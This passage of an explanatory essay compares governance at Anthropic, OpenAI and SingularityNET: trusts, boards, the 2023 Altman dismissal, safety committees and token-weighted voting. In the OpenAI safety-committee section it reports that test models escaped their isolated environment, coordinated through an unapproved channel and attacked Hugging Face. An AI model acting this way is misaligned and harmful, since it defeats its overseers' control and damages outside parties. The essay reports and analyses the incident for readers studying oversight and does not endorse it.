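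If Mowshowitz is right, Class E also protects the trust, because the founders cannot overrule the trust alone. That protection would depend on how independent the employees are. They work for the founders, many own stock, and they would lose their votes by moving to a rival. In 2023 most of OpenAI's staff sided with their chief executive against the board that had dismissed him. But some of Anthropic's employees took the job because they worry about AI, and anyone proposing to abolish the trust would have to persuade them. Employees would probably back the founders in a dispute over one director, but might well oppose them if they tried to end the trust.

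### After the founders leave

The trust will be hardest to overrule once the F share expires. No group will then hold half of the votes, so a supermajority would have to come from scattered shareholders, many of whom do not vote. Lichtenberg reports that the trust's own share has no expiry date.

The board will also change more slowly, because the directors will then serve staggered three-year terms. Seven directors would be split into groups of two, two and three, with one group elected each year, so winning four seats would take at least two annual elections. This protects the company from a hostile buyer, but it could also limit the trust. Under Delaware law, stockholders can remove directors with staggered terms only for cause unless the charter provides otherwise, so the trust's right to dismiss its own directors without cause would depend on the charter's wording.

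Anthropic has also planned for the trust losing its share. The Standard reports that even if the Class T stock passed to someone with no commitment to the mission, the directors would still have to follow the provisions on the company's public benefit purpose. Anthropic says it wants to keep its flexibility in case circumstances change. This looks like a weak backup, because the directors may not care much about the mission if the holder of the share does not.

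### Four directors and a vacancy

The trust's main visible work has been choosing directors. It appointed the software entrepreneur Jay Kreps in 2024, Reed Hastings in 2025, and Chris Liddell and Vas Narasimhan in early 2026. It removed none of them. Kreps resigned in May 2026, and the other three were still directors in October.

The vacancy lasted at least until early October. In late September, according to Business Standard, Anthropic was asking its shareholders to approve the founders' 50.1%, so the company was settling who would control it while the board had three directors from the trust instead of four.

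The trustees probably agreed to give up some of their power. Before the listing, the trust could fill four seats freely. Afterwards, one of the four needed the consent of a committee that the founders will probably control. This change seems to harm Class T's special rights, so Delaware's default rule would require approval from the class, whose only member is the trust. If the trustees did approve it, accepting less power was their most important decision so far. They may have had good reasons, such as avoiding a long fight before the listing or believing that the founders would protect the mission better than shareholders would. But Anthropic could also have made the change by a route that did not require the trust's consent, so neither the vote nor the reasons are certain.

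The trustees must have no financial stake in Anthropic, but the directors they choose can have one. Financial Express reports that Hastings holds 9,410 shares through restricted stock units, worth about $1 million at the opening price of $111.50. A charitable fund he set up said it might buy up to $300 million of shares in the offering, but made no commitment. The trustees' lack of a stake therefore protects the choice of directors but not the directors' votes, although $1 million is unlikely to sway a billionaire and the fund's gains would go to charity.

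### The safety policy and the Pentagon

Two events in 2026 tested the commitments the trust exists to protect. Anthropic adopted a third version of its safety policy, and it fell out with the Pentagon after seeking assurances that the military would not use its Claude models for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz relays a complaint by Nathan Calvin, an AI policy advocate, that the new policy abandoned the company's promise to slow down or stop unilaterally if it could not give enough assurance about the risks.

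The trustees should have had a chance to object to that change, because the May 2025 policy required the board to consult the trust before approving amendments. If they objected, they failed to prevent the change and did not remove any of their directors over it. If they agreed, and Calvin describes the change correctly, they accepted the end of one of the company's strictest promises. Agreement would be defensible, because a company that stops alone may hand the lead to less careful rivals. Mowshowitz reports a similar argument about slowing down in Anthropic's prospectus.

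The evidence on the Pentagon dispute is just as limited. In October 2026 Dario Amodei answered Calvin's list of the company's disappointing decisions with a list of sacrifices it had made for safety. Amodei's list, as Mowshowitz relays it, includes the clash with the Pentagon, the delay of a model called Mythos and the gift of 5% of the company's stock to a public benefit fund. Calvin's includes the new safety policy. Neither list mentions an act of the trust. This is weak evidence, since both men were arguing about the company as a whole, and private advice from the trustees would not appear in such lists even if it worked. But it means nobody can cite these events as proof that the trust works.

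The trust may also have less influence over important decisions than its board seats suggest. Kevin Frazier, who directs an AI law programme at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker that he had seen no explicit rule in the prospectus requiring decisions such as the release of a dangerous model to go to the board. If executives make those decisions themselves, the trust's directors can object only after they hear about them.

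### Protection from investors, and from everyone else

The best argument for this structure is that it lets Anthropic turn down money. HeadTopics' *Anthropic IPO Filings Detail Governance Structure and Public Benefit Trust*, a rewritten CTV News story, reports that Berkeley law professor Stavros Gadinis drew a comparison with Elon Musk's purchase of Twitter. Twitter's directors had to choose between resisting Musk and their duty to accept a high price for the shareholders. Directors of a public benefit corporation could have also weighed other interests. A buyer of Anthropic would also have to get past the founders' votes and the trust's directors, which matters if the company is right that a hostile government might want its models.

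Anthropic disclosed the founders' 50.1% on the cover of its prospectus, so investors who dislike the arrangement can decline to buy. The Legal 500's lawyer contrasts this with Cloudflare, an internet company whose founders tried to add such control seven years after its listing and ended up in court. Special founder shares are also common now. Lichtenberg cites data from Jay Ritter, a finance professor at the University of Florida, showing that 41% of American companies that went public in 2025 had more than one class of stock, compared with about 10% over the previous 45 years. Technology companies with several classes beat comparable stocks by about 19 percentage points over their first three years, while those with one class trailed by 2.4 points. But the founders of the most promising companies can demand the most control, so this difference doesn't show that founder control causes good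 returns, and it doesn't measure safety.

*Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via 'Founder LLC'*, a Reuters story in The Straits Times, points out that Anthropic spreads power among seven people, whereas SpaceX's recent listing concentrated it in Musk. The founders have also promised to give away 80% of their stock, which should weaken their financial motives, but they would still be very rich with the remaining 20%, and giving stock away does not reduce the F share's votes.

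The argument against insulating a company from its investors is that it also shuts out those with good advice. In August 2026 Meta, whose founder Mark Zuckerberg controls its shareholder votes, agreed to pay up to $18 billion to resolve concerns about children's safety. According to The Straits Times, the company had for years pushed back against shareholder activists who raised the subject at annual meetings. Those investors wanted more caution, but their votes could not force a change. Anthropic tells buyers of Class A shares that they "generally will not be able to affect the outcome of any matter" that stockholders vote on. That will apply to investors worried about dangerous models as much as to those who want faster growth.

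With investors shut out, much depends on who the founders and trustees are. Frazier called the choice of five trustees "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals", and said the founders' role in choosing the first trustees could help preserve the mission or cast doubt on the trustees' independence. Critics also have little to measure the trustees against. Sarah Kreps, who directs Cornell University's Tech Policy Institute, said the real test will come when the public benefit becomes costly, and that people immersed in Silicon Valley might not ask the right questions about how to measure that benefit.

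The Journal article probably overstated the trust's power when it described the trust as able to block important decisions. Such a power would make secrecy a more serious fault. The charter gave the trust advance notice of certain actions, and Anthropic's prospectus gives Class T no vote on general stockholder matters, so any blocking would have to go through the directors. Now that the trust agreement is public, the more useful disclosure would be a regular account of what the trustees asked the company to do and whether it did it. Shareholders could not use such an account to vote the trustees out, but it could help employees if they ever have to decide whether to defend the trustees.

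## Who chooses OpenAI's directors, and what happened when they dismissed the chief executive?

In November 2023 the nonprofit board that controlled OpenAI dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman. Nearly the whole staff sided with him and threatened to leave. Within five days Altman had his job back, and three of the four directors who had removed him had agreed to leave the board. The board had full legal power to dismiss him, so the episode is unusually good evidence of how effective such power is in practice.

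### A nonprofit board above a company

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit with a mission to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do most valuable work at least as well as people, benefits all of humanity. In 2019 it created a for-profit subsidiary to raise money. Investors could earn profits up to a cap, and anything above the cap would go to the nonprofit.

Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025), by lawyers and policy advocates who opposed the later changes, describes the nonprofit's control in those years as "management-level". The nonprofit's own board governed the business, rather than only electing the subsidiary's directors. Microsoft's licence to OpenAI's technology excluded AGI, so the board could have decided not to sell AGI.

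The nonprofit's board chose its own members, and no outsider had a vote. Its independent members held no equity in the company. According to The Mendocino Voice (2026), Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur who joined the board in 2018, later testified that she had thought the structure could resist pressure from investors. But the structure worked only if the company's leaders kept the board informed.

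The board had six members in November 2023. Three worked at OpenAI: Altman, the president Greg Brockman, who chaired the board, and the chief scientist Ilya Sutskever. The others were McCauley, Adam D'Angelo, who runs the question-and-answer site Quora, and Helen Toner of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. These three independent directors were only half of the board, so they needed an insider's vote to remove Altman, and Sutskever provided it.

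### Five days in November 2023

Sutskever had been weighing his concerns about Altman's leadership for about a year, according to Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk*. Toner testified that the dismissal began when Sutskever asked to talk and described those concerns. Sutskever and Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, then supplied documents to support them, according to *Mira Murati’s deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman’s ouster*, a summary of evidence from a 2026 trial. The four directors did not tell Brockman, the board's chair, about their plans.

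They announced the decision on Friday 17 November. In its statement, OpenAI (2023) said Altman had not been "consistently candid in his communications with the board", which made it harder for the board to do its job. The statement gave no examples. Murati became interim chief executive. The board also removed Brockman as chair and expected him to stay on as an employee, but he resigned the same day.

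Fortune (2023) reported that Murati then tried to bring Altman back. On 19 November the board replaced her with Emmett Shear, a co-founder of Twitch, who became its second new chief executive in three days. Shear threatened to resign unless the directors showed him evidence of wrongdoing, according to *The CEO Is O̶u̶t̶ In*, a newsletter account from that month. Meanwhile, McCauley testified, directors were hearing that Altman and Brockman were telephoning employees to say, "There's been an evil coup."

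More than 750 employees, out of about 770 according to press reports at the time, signed a letter threatening to resign and join Microsoft. Microsoft had invested $13 billion in OpenAI, and its chief executive, Satya Nadella, openly backed Altman. After his return, Altman wrote in a message to staff, which OpenAI published, that Microsoft had been "ready to welcome all of us" if the effort to get the company back had failed.

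The board gave in on 21 November, and Altman returned as chief executive. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left the board. Sutskever had by then said he regretted his part in the dismissal. D'Angelo stayed, and the two new directors were Bret Taylor, a former co-chief executive of the software company Salesforce, who became chair, and Larry Summers, a former US Treasury secretary. Microsoft got a non-voting observer.

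The old directors won two concessions. Neither Altman nor Brockman joined the new board, and the new board promised an independent review. Altman regained his seat less than four months later, in March 2024.

The formal rule for choosing directors had not changed. Sitting directors still approved their successors, and employees and Microsoft had no vote. But the directors had just dismissed the chief executive, and they approved successors he was willing to work under.

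### What the review found and what the directors said

In December 2023 the new board hired the law firm WilmerHale to investigate the dismissal. Taylor and Summers chose the firm and received its findings, and both owed their seats to the deal that had reversed the dismissal. WilmerHale reviewed more than 30,000 documents and interviewed dozens of people. OpenAI published only its own summary, which attributed the dismissal to a breakdown in trust between Altman and the previous board.

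In the summary, WilmerHale concluded that the board's public statement accurately described its reasons and that the board had acted within its broad discretion. Taylor told reporters that the review had also found that the old directors acted in good faith, according to OODA Loop (2024). WilmerHale criticised them for dismissing Altman quickly, without warning important partners, making a full inquiry or letting him answer their concerns. It found that they had expected the dismissal to solve a management problem and had not foreseen that the company might fall apart.

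WilmerHale also found that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal". This does little to settle whether the dismissal was justified, because a board can dismiss a chief executive even when it doesn't have to.

The directors testified before a jury in 2026, when Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI went to trial. McCauley described three groups of concerns: resistance to oversight, lies, and complaints from senior colleagues. Toner said the cause was a pattern of behaviour rather than a single act, as reported by Robertson and Lopatto (2026). She had learned of ChatGPT from screenshots on Twitter and was used to the board being poorly informed. Murati testified that Altman had told people contradictory things, according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos,' distrust* (2026). Altman told the court he was an honest and trustworthy businessman.

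Musk's lawyers wanted testimony that would hurt Altman, but Toner had already said much the same in a 2024 podcast, two years before the trial.

WilmerHale found that the decision did not arise from concerns about the safety of OpenAI's products or the pace of development. The directors' testimony mostly fits that finding, since they complained of dishonesty and did not point to a dangerous model. But honesty and safety are hard to separate when a part-time board learns about safety mainly from the chief executive, because directors who cannot trust what they hear about ordinary matters cannot rely on what they hear about dangers either. McCauley said the directors doubted whether they were exercising meaningful oversight at a time when the stakes for safety were about to rise.

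### Why the board lost

Many people blame the board's poor communication for the failure of the dismissal, and there is good evidence for this. The directors gave the staff one vague sentence of explanation, while Altman and Brockman were reportedly telling them there had been a coup. The strongest evidence is that the board had not convinced even Emmett Shear, whom it had picked as interim chief executive. A fuller explanation might have divided the employees.

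It probably would not have been enough. Murati had helped to assemble the case against Altman and, according to the trial evidence, privately supported the initial decision, yet she was in touch with him about returning and worked to bring him back. She had the information but had presumably concluded that the company could not survive without him.

WilmerHale accepted that the board had the authority to dismiss Altman, and the decision was reversed without a court. But the directors had no control over the people and money the company depended on. Microsoft supplied much of the capital and computing power and had rights to OpenAI's existing technology. By offering to hire the staff, it gave them a way to leave together and continue much of the same work. California law generally does not enforce agreements that stop employees from joining a competitor. If the board had held out, it would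 have kept control of OpenAI's models but had hardly any staff left to run them.

Employees' equity gave them a strong financial reason to want Altman back. According to press reports, his dismissal put in doubt a planned sale of employees' shares that would have valued OpenAI at about $86 billion. The independent directors had no such stake, which protected their judgement but also meant they were asking hundreds of people to accept a loss they did not share.

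Equity's influence on the signatures is hard to measure, because nearly everyone signed and no one can compare employees with large holdings to those with none. The number of signatures also overstates the staff's support for Altman. Rosie Campbell, who worked on AI safety, told the jury she had signed because she feared that employees would otherwise end up at Microsoft, which she thought would care less about safety. She believed Altman's return was the best way to keep OpenAI from falling apart.

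Microsoft's offer probably mattered most, because without it hundreds of employees would have had to find new jobs separately, and many might have waited for an explanation. Equity gave many employees a reason to use the offer. The board also communicated poorly and lost the support of people who might have hesitated. A better statement might have prevented such a complete defeat, but a board that wants to win this kind of dispute needs to know beforehand who would stay.

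### How the nonprofit kept control in 2025

In December 2024 OpenAI proposed turning its subsidiary into a public benefit corporation that would have run the business. The nonprofit would have hired staff for charitable work in areas such as health, education and science. It would have owned shares in the corporation but would no longer have chosen all the directors.

Under Delaware law, the state's attorney general represents the beneficiaries of a nonprofit, who in OpenAI's case are all of humanity. Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, opened a review in October 2024 and hired outside lawyers and the financial advisers Moelis, according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, supervises charitable assets held in his state. After both attorneys general pressed the company,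 OpenAI announced in May 2025 that the nonprofit would stay in control.

The restructuring took effect on 28 October 2025. The nonprofit became the OpenAI Foundation and the company became OpenAI Group, a public benefit corporation. The Foundation gave up its claim to profits above the cap. In return it received 26% of the ordinary stock and a warrant entitling it to more shares if the share price rises more than tenfold over 15 years. Microsoft held about 27%, and employees and other investors held the remaining 47%. The Foundation controls the company through a separate class of stock, Class N.

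| Power over OpenAI Group | Who holds it | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| Appoint directors | The Foundation alone | Lasts only while the Foundation holds Class N |
| Remove directors | The Foundation, or two thirds of stockholder votes | Other stockholders can remove at most a third of the board in 12 months |
| Require safety measures or halt a release | The Foundation's Safety and Security Committee | The contract setting out its approval right is not public |
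| Change the mission, sell major assets or issue most kinds of new voting stock | The company, with the Foundation's written consent | California gets 21 days' notice of some of these changes |

The other stockholders would find it hard to remove a director without the Foundation's support. If each ordinary share carried one vote, reaching the required two thirds when the restructuring closed would have taken about nine tenths of the shares the Foundation didn't hold, and would have been impossible without Microsoft. The Foundation would also choose the replacements. But much of this protection depends on the Foundation's 26% stake, and that percentage will fall if the company issues shares to new investors.

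The attorneys general also won a rule that, on safety and security matters, OpenAI Group's directors must consider only the mission, not stockholders' financial interests. This is stricter than an ordinary public benefit corporation's duty to balance interests. The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) applies the same rule to the safety committee. OpenAI has not published how it decides what counts as a safety matter, so it is unclear whether the rule would cover, for example, a decision to spend less on monitoring a model it uses only internally.

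Not For Private Gain considers the result much better than OpenAI's first proposal but worse than the structure it replaced. The nonprofit no longer has a special right to decide what happens to AGI. The group also points out that the warrant pays off only if the company grows very fast, which could lead the Foundation's directors to favour speed when the public needs caution. That objection seems right, though the Foundation's 26% stake already gave it a large interest in the company's success.

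### The advisory commission

In April 2025, while the attorneys general were deciding, OpenAI appointed outsiders to a commission on its nonprofit. The commission had 90 days to gather views and advise the board on OpenAI's philanthropy. It was led by Daniel Zingale, a former adviser to California governors, and its four other members included the labour organiser Dolores Huerta. They heard from hundreds of nonprofit and community leaders and reported in July.

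OpenAI then created a $50 million People-First AI Fund for nonprofit and community organisations. When it announced its completed restructuring and a $25 billion commitment to health and to protection against AI's risks, it said the commitment built on the fund and the commission's recommendations. The commission could only advise, and OpenAI had picked its members. OpenAI asked them how to give money away, but did not ask who should choose the directors.

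Eyes on OpenAI, a coalition of more than 60 California nonprofits, urged the attorneys general to make OpenAI transfer its charitable assets to an independent organisation. According to San Jose Inside's *OpenAI Cuts Sweetheart Deal with CA Attorney General*, the coalition's model was Blue Cross of California, a nonprofit insurer that moved assets into a for-profit subsidiary in the 1990s and later gave more than $3 billion in stock to two foundations. In April 2025, nonprofits, labour leaders and foundations sent California's attorney general a similar petition. In its *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025), OpenAI accused the petitioners of "serious misconceptions" about its charitable work. The attorneys general left the assets and control with OpenAI's existing nonprofit.

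### Nearly the same people on both boards

On paper the Foundation has far more power over its company's board than Anthropic's trust has. But the Foundation's directors have mostly appointed themselves.

| When | Directors of the nonprofit |
|---|---|
| Before the dismissal, November 2023 | Altman, Brockman, Sutskever, D'Angelo, McCauley, Toner |
| After Altman's return | Taylor, Summers, D'Angelo |
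| March 2024 | Taylor, Summers, D'Angelo, Altman, Sue Desmond-Hellmann, Nicole Seligman, Fidji Simo |
| June 2026 | Taylor, D'Angelo, Altman, Desmond-Hellmann, Seligman, Zico Kolter, Paul Nakasone, Adebayo Ogunlesi |
| September 2026 | The June members plus David Vélez, Robin Vince and Paul Christiano |

Kolter and Christiano are the only Foundation directors who are not also company directors. If no one else has left, the other nine of the Foundation's eleven directors, including Altman, sit on both boards. A majority is six, so replacing the company's directors would need the votes of at least four people who are company directors themselves. OpenAI says it arranged the boards this way to avoid "fragmented governance". That has some merit, because the 2023 directors were hampered by knowing too little about the company, but directors cannot easily supervise a board they also sit on.

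The attorneys general tried to limit the overlap between the two boards. Directors who serve on both must take annual training on their separate duties. Within a year of the restructuring, the Foundation also had to have a second director, in addition to Kolter, who was not on the company's board. In July 2026 OpenAI added Vélez, who runs the digital bank Nubank, and Vince, who runs the financial company BNY, but they joined both boards. Not For Private Gain (2026) noted that OpenAI's website features both companies as customers.

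Christiano's appointment in September met the deadline under Delaware's terms, which call for two directors who are not on the company's board. California's agreement refers to "at least one current NFP director" (NFP means the nonprofit). Read literally, this requires someone who was already on the nonprofit's board in October 2025 to give up a company seat, and OpenAI also said, in describing its structure, that a second director would "transition" to the Foundation alone. Christiano was new to the board, and the earlier dual directors all kept both seats. The appointment still serves the purpose of the condition at least as well, because a newcomer has not spent years making the company's decisions.

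Christiano, who was a founding trustee at Anthropic, led alignment research at OpenAI until 2021 and advises the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The OpenAI Foundation says he will stay out of OpenAI matters and all model evaluations at the center. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) wrote that he saw a meaningful risk of irreversible loss of control over AI in the very near term, and that he did not think the industry, including OpenAI, was on track to reduce it to an acceptable level. He called his appointment neither an endorsement nor a criticism of OpenAI's safety practices. He has experience that the 2023 board lacked when it depended on executives to tell it about safety, but he will still depend on the company for information about its unreleased models.

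### What has the safety committee stopped?

The Foundation's strongest specific power belongs to its Safety and Security Committee. OpenAI set up the committee in May 2024, shortly after the departure of Sutskever and Jan Leike, who had led work on controlling future AI systems. Leike had publicly accused the company of neglecting safety. The committee's first members included Altman, so the chief executive was helping to oversee his own decisions, as Fortune (2024) noted. In September, OpenAI removed Altman from the committee and made Kolter, a machine-learning professor at Carnegie Mellon University, its chair. Engadget's *OpenAI's new safety board has more power and no Sam Altman* names D'Angelo, Nakasone and Seligman as the other members.

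Those three are also company directors. If no one has left, they are still three of the committee's five members now that Christiano has joined. They must set aside stockholders' interests when they act for the committee, but they consider them again when they vote on the company's business plans.

The committee can require changes to a model or stop its release even if the model passes the company's own risk thresholds. Kolter told the Associated Press in 2025 that the committee considers everyday harms as well as catastrophic risks, and the resulting report in Fortune (2025) gives the example of a chatbot so badly designed that it damages people's mental health. Kolter can attend the company's board meetings as an observer and receives the same information as its directors.

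When the restructuring was announced, the consumer advocate Robert Weissman called the nonprofit's control "illusory". In The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025), he argued that there was no evidence that the nonprofit had ever imposed its values on the company. The 2023 dismissal was a failed attempt to do something like that. Testimony at Musk's trial was better evidence against Weissman's claim. On 12 May 2026, Kolter told the court that the committee had formally requested delays to models twice, and that its requests for more data had held up releases on many other occasions. He said the company had not resisted.

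The delays Kolter described under oath are the only known cases in which the Foundation or its committee held up a decision at OpenAI. They are stronger evidence of influence than exists for most AI oversight councils, but the public does not know which models were affected, how long the delays lasted or what changed as a result. The lack of resistance from executives could mean that they respect the committee, or that it has never asked them for a major concession.

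In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that models it was testing had escaped their isolated environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. About 1,200 agents had exchanged messages through an unapproved channel, and about 700 took part in the attack. OpenAI took a week to realise that its own models were responsible. Its staff had linked suspicious activity to the test on 27 June but advised that stopping it "was not required". After the agents crashed an internal server on 4 July, the company patched it and resumed the tests three days later.

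The committee could not have prevented this by stopping a release, because the models did the damage before release. It also has authority over how OpenAI develops models, so it could in principle have demanded better isolation or monitoring. No one outside OpenAI knows whether executives told the committee about the earlier warnings. OpenAI says the committee is overseeing its investigation. The company paused some training and testing of its Astra model because of its hacking ability, then restarted its largest training run on 28 August, but it has not said what part the committee played in either decision.

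Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the Foundation employs anyone to help oversee the company, although it has hired people to make grants. The safety committee's members are part-time directors. The shortage of help looks like a choice, because the agreement with California entitles the Foundation to use the company's staff, research and models without charge, and lets the Foundation's board decide what it needs if it and the company disagree. At the trial Taylor called the nonprofit a "grantmaking organization" and said the company was the part that "ensures safety". This was an odd thing for the chair of both boards to say, since the attorneys general had made the nonprofit's safety committee a condition of the restructuring. A single full-time team reporting to Kolter would make it much easier for the committee to use its powers.

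### Musk's lawsuit, the attorneys general and a stock listing

Musk, who helped found OpenAI and gave it about $38 million, sued in 2024. He accused Altman, Brockman and Microsoft of "stealing a charity" and wanted the court to remove both executives. A consortium led by xAI, Musk's own AI company, also made a formal takeover offer, Taylor testified, according to DW. The board rejected it, and the bidders could not appeal to shareholders, as they could in an ordinary company, because a nonprofit has none.

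The trial produced sworn testimony about the 2023 dismissal and the committee's delays, but no judgement on whether the nonprofit had kept its promises. On 18 May 2026 a nine-member advisory jury decided unanimously, in less than two hours, that Musk had sued too late. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers agreed and dismissed the case (Michigan Public, 2026). The jurors found that any harm to Musk came before the legal cut-off dates, which fell in 2021 or 2022 depending on the claim. Musk said he would appeal (International Business Times, *Musk-Altman Feud Latest*, 2026).

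The jury therefore never ruled on the evidence of David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School whom Musk's lawyers paid $1,500 an hour. He testified that the nonprofit had given up significant value in its 2023 deal with Microsoft and in the 2025 restructuring without properly assessing what it got in return. OpenAI's lawyer answered that the nonprofit's stake was now worth about $200 billion and asked whether it was too poor to pursue any part of its mission. Schizer replied that it could have had more. Neither point shows whether the nonprofit still controls the company, since it could be very rich but have little influence.

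With Musk's case dismissed, the attorneys general are best placed to enforce the nonprofit's duties. California can take a dispute over the agreement to a court in San Francisco, and OpenAI cannot end the agreement without the state's consent. Executives must be available to meet Bonta's office every quarter, and members of the Foundation's strategy committee twice a year. No one publishes what they discuss. The company must also publish a yearly report on its progress towards the mission. As of September 2026, the first was nearly due but had not been published.

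OpenAI reportedly plans to list its shares in 2027 or sooner, which would test these arrangements. Selling ordinary shares does not by itself end the Foundation's right to appoint directors, and the company would need the Foundation's written consent to weaken that right. The Foundation's board also decides whether to give up Class N. The Foundation must give California 21 days' notice before agreeing to a change of control. This gives the state enough time to go to court, but the agreement gives the attorney general no veto. Anthropic's trust lost its free choice of one director when that company listed. If investors ask OpenAI for something similar, most of the people deciding for the Foundation will also be directors of the company raising the money.

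## What happens when token holders elect the council?

Some AI projects raise money by issuing cryptocurrency tokens and let the holders vote on how the project is run. One of them, SingularityNET, held an election in October 2023 for a three-member Supervisory Council, and fewer than 100 voters took part. Within six months the council publicly opposed a merger that the project's leaders wanted, but the merger went ahead.

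### Why these projects promise elections

Tokens are units of a cryptocurrency. People hold them in wallets, which are accounts on a public ledger that many computers keep jointly. SingularityNET hosts a marketplace for AI software, Fetch.ai hosts a network for AI agents, and Ocean Protocol hosts an exchange for data. Each project issued its own token, which customers needed to pay for services.

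Mayer Brown's *Three-Body Problem* (2024), a law firm's analysis of the merger of these three projects, describes how token holders usually get their votes. A company builds the system and assigns a large share of the tokens to a nonprofit foundation. Major changes then need a majority vote of all token holders or of a smaller group. Such projects often call themselves decentralised autonomous organisations (DAOs).

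Promising token holders a vote is partly a selling point, since a project that advertises freedom from corporate control has to explain who is in control instead. SingularityNET, which Ben Goertzel founded in 2017 to develop AGI that benefits people, also has a safety reason, because it holds that no central power should control AGI.

In 2019 SingularityNET published a plan to widen voting in steps, with one vote per token. Token holders would decide minor changes for two years, then major ones by a 51% majority, rising to 65% from the fifth year. The project later held votes on large strategic decisions, which needed 65% to pass. But token holders could only approve or reject proposals from the SingularityNET Foundation, which runs the project. Only the Foundation could call a vote, and it decided which wallets qualified and how to count them.

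### The 2023 election

SingularityNET already had a Supervisory Council, whose members included David Orban and Penny Wong, when it asked its community in spring 2023 what a "renewed" council should do (SingularityNET, 2023). On open calls, token holders discussed the members' duties, pay, length of service and voting method.

The Foundation then wrote the call for candidates and the application forms, set the budget and chose how to weight the votes. No rule required it to follow the discussions, according to the new council's report, SingularityNET's *Decentralization Blueprint*. Any token holder could rate the candidates from 1 to 5, and ratings from people with more tokens counted for more. The Foundation did not explain how it turned the ratings into winners.

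Two of the Blueprint's four main authors were council members with reasons to resent the Foundation. But another worked for the Foundation, which also paid for the document, so the criticisms of the election are probably fair.

The winners took office on 24 October 2023 for a six-month term and served about seven months. They recalled realising at their first meeting that "we had no idea why the voters had voted for us". This is a predictable problem with this kind of ballot, because a token holder can give a candidate five out of five for wanting faster or slower development, and the total is the same either way.

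The Foundation also controlled the council's money. Each month, 1.5% of newly issued tokens went to the council's wallet, and a third of that passed to a volunteer programme. Foundation staff held the keys to the wallet and reviewed individual expenses. The council could pay its members and hire helpers, but only with the consent of five Foundation employees on a task force that worked alongside it. The council needed their consent even though it and its appointees could outnumber them on the task force, which could have up to 12 members: the five employees, the three elected council members and four people the council chose.

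SingularityNET's elected Supervisory Council had only advisory power. Unlike a German company's supervisory board, it could not appoint or dismiss managers. Its main task was to deliver a preliminary, non-binding plan for decentralising the project. It was also asked to suggest how to supervise the balance between speed and safety.

### One large holder against 99 small ones

Suppose one person holds 10,000 tokens and 99 others hold 100 each. Token-weighted voting gives one vote per token, so the large holder has 10,000 votes and the others have 9,900 combined. The large holder wins every simple-majority vote, even if all the others vote together against them.

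A 65% threshold reduces the large holder's power less than it seems to. The large holder, who owns just over half of the tokens, can no longer guarantee that a proposal passes but can still block any proposal alone. If the large holder supports a proposal, at least 54 of the 99 small holders would have to vote against it to block it. They can do that only if they hear about the proposal, understand it and bother to vote.

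Square-root voting is the usual way to limit the power of large token holders. Each wallet gets votes equal to the square root of the tokens in it. People often call this quadratic voting, because doubling your votes takes four times as many tokens. Larger holders still get more votes, but many small holders can outvote them. For example, a wallet with 10,000 tokens gets 100 votes, while 99 wallets with 100 tokens each get 990 votes in total.

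The rule's weakness is that it applies to wallets, and anyone can open as many as they like. If the large holder divides the 10,000 tokens equally among 99 wallets, each wallet has about 101 tokens and about 10 votes, for a total of about 995, which already beats the 990. The small holders can split their tokens too, but all 99 people have to do it, while the large holder needs only one short program.

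| Voting rule | Large holder's votes | Small holders' votes |
|---|---|---|
| One vote per token | 10,000 | 9,900 |
| Square root, one wallet each | 100 | 990 |
| Square root, large holder uses 100 wallets | 1,000 | 990 |
| Square root, everyone puts each token in its own wallet | 10,000 | 9,900 |

When all holders split their tokens across as many wallets as possible, the result is the same as one vote per token. Square-root voting therefore works only if the project can tell which wallets belong to the same person. The Blueprint lists a tool for this, Gitcoin Passport, which collects evidence that a real and distinct person owns a wallet. Such checks take away some of the anonymity that draws many people to cryptocurrency. They also raise the question of why a project that can identify its voters shouldn't simply give each of them one vote.

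SingularityNET uses a form of quadratic voting in Deep Funding, its grant programme for outside developers. Only about 100 wallets took part, and the Blueprint says that competing applicants were most likely voting among themselves. Quadratic voting limits the influence of large holders, but it cannot help much when the voters are mainly applicants for the money.

### Who turns up

When turnout is low, it takes fewer tokens to win. If only 20 of the 99 small holders in the example vote, they cast 2,000 votes, and anyone with 2,001 tokens, about a tenth of the total, can outvote them under token-weighted voting. SingularityNET's council election had fewer than 100 voters, so a few large holders may well have decided it, but the Foundation's opaque count makes this impossible to confirm.

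Ownership in token-governed projects tends to be very uneven. Chainalysis, which analyses cryptocurrency transactions, reported in 2022 that in several of the ten large DAOs it studied, fewer than 1% of holders had 90% of the voting power. Such figures can overstate concentration, because an exchange may hold tokens for thousands of customers in one wallet, or understate it, because a rich holder may use many wallets.

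Cardano, a blockchain project outside AI, did better on turnout. Lido Nation's *Governance for a Decentralized Future* reports that 1,140 wallets took part in a token-weighted election for five seats, while earlier elections on video calls drew a few dozen voters per seat. Two thirds of the wallets, about 760, each held less than 10,000 ada, Cardano's currency. Together they held at most 7.6 million ada, so a single wallet with that amount could have cancelled out all their votes. High turnout under this voting rule therefore does not mean that ordinary holders decided the result.

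People can also buy votes without buying tokens, through platforms where token holders sell their votes. Arbitrum, a network for processing cryptocurrency transactions, has a computer games fund with a five-seat council. Under the rules in *2026 AGV Council Elections*, if votes bought on these platforms change who wins a seat, the winner must face a second vote of all token holders, even if someone else bought the votes. If the candidate would have won anyway, the result stands.

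The rule is meant to undo vote-buying in cases where it matters, on the assumption that some will occur. It works only if bought votes can be identified, which is realistic on a public platform but much harder after a private deal. Arbitrum also fills some seats without an open contest. According to *25 November, 2025* (2025), a notice on the project's forum, the sitting council nominated two people to provide continuity and asked token holders to confirm them. This gives the project some protection against a bought or careless result, but it also lets the council help choose its own members.

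### The merger vote

In March 2024 SingularityNET, Fetch.ai and Ocean Protocol announced that they would merge their tokens and form the Artificial Superintelligence Alliance. The three foundations would stay separate. The merged token would be worth about $7.5 billion, counting tokens not yet issued.

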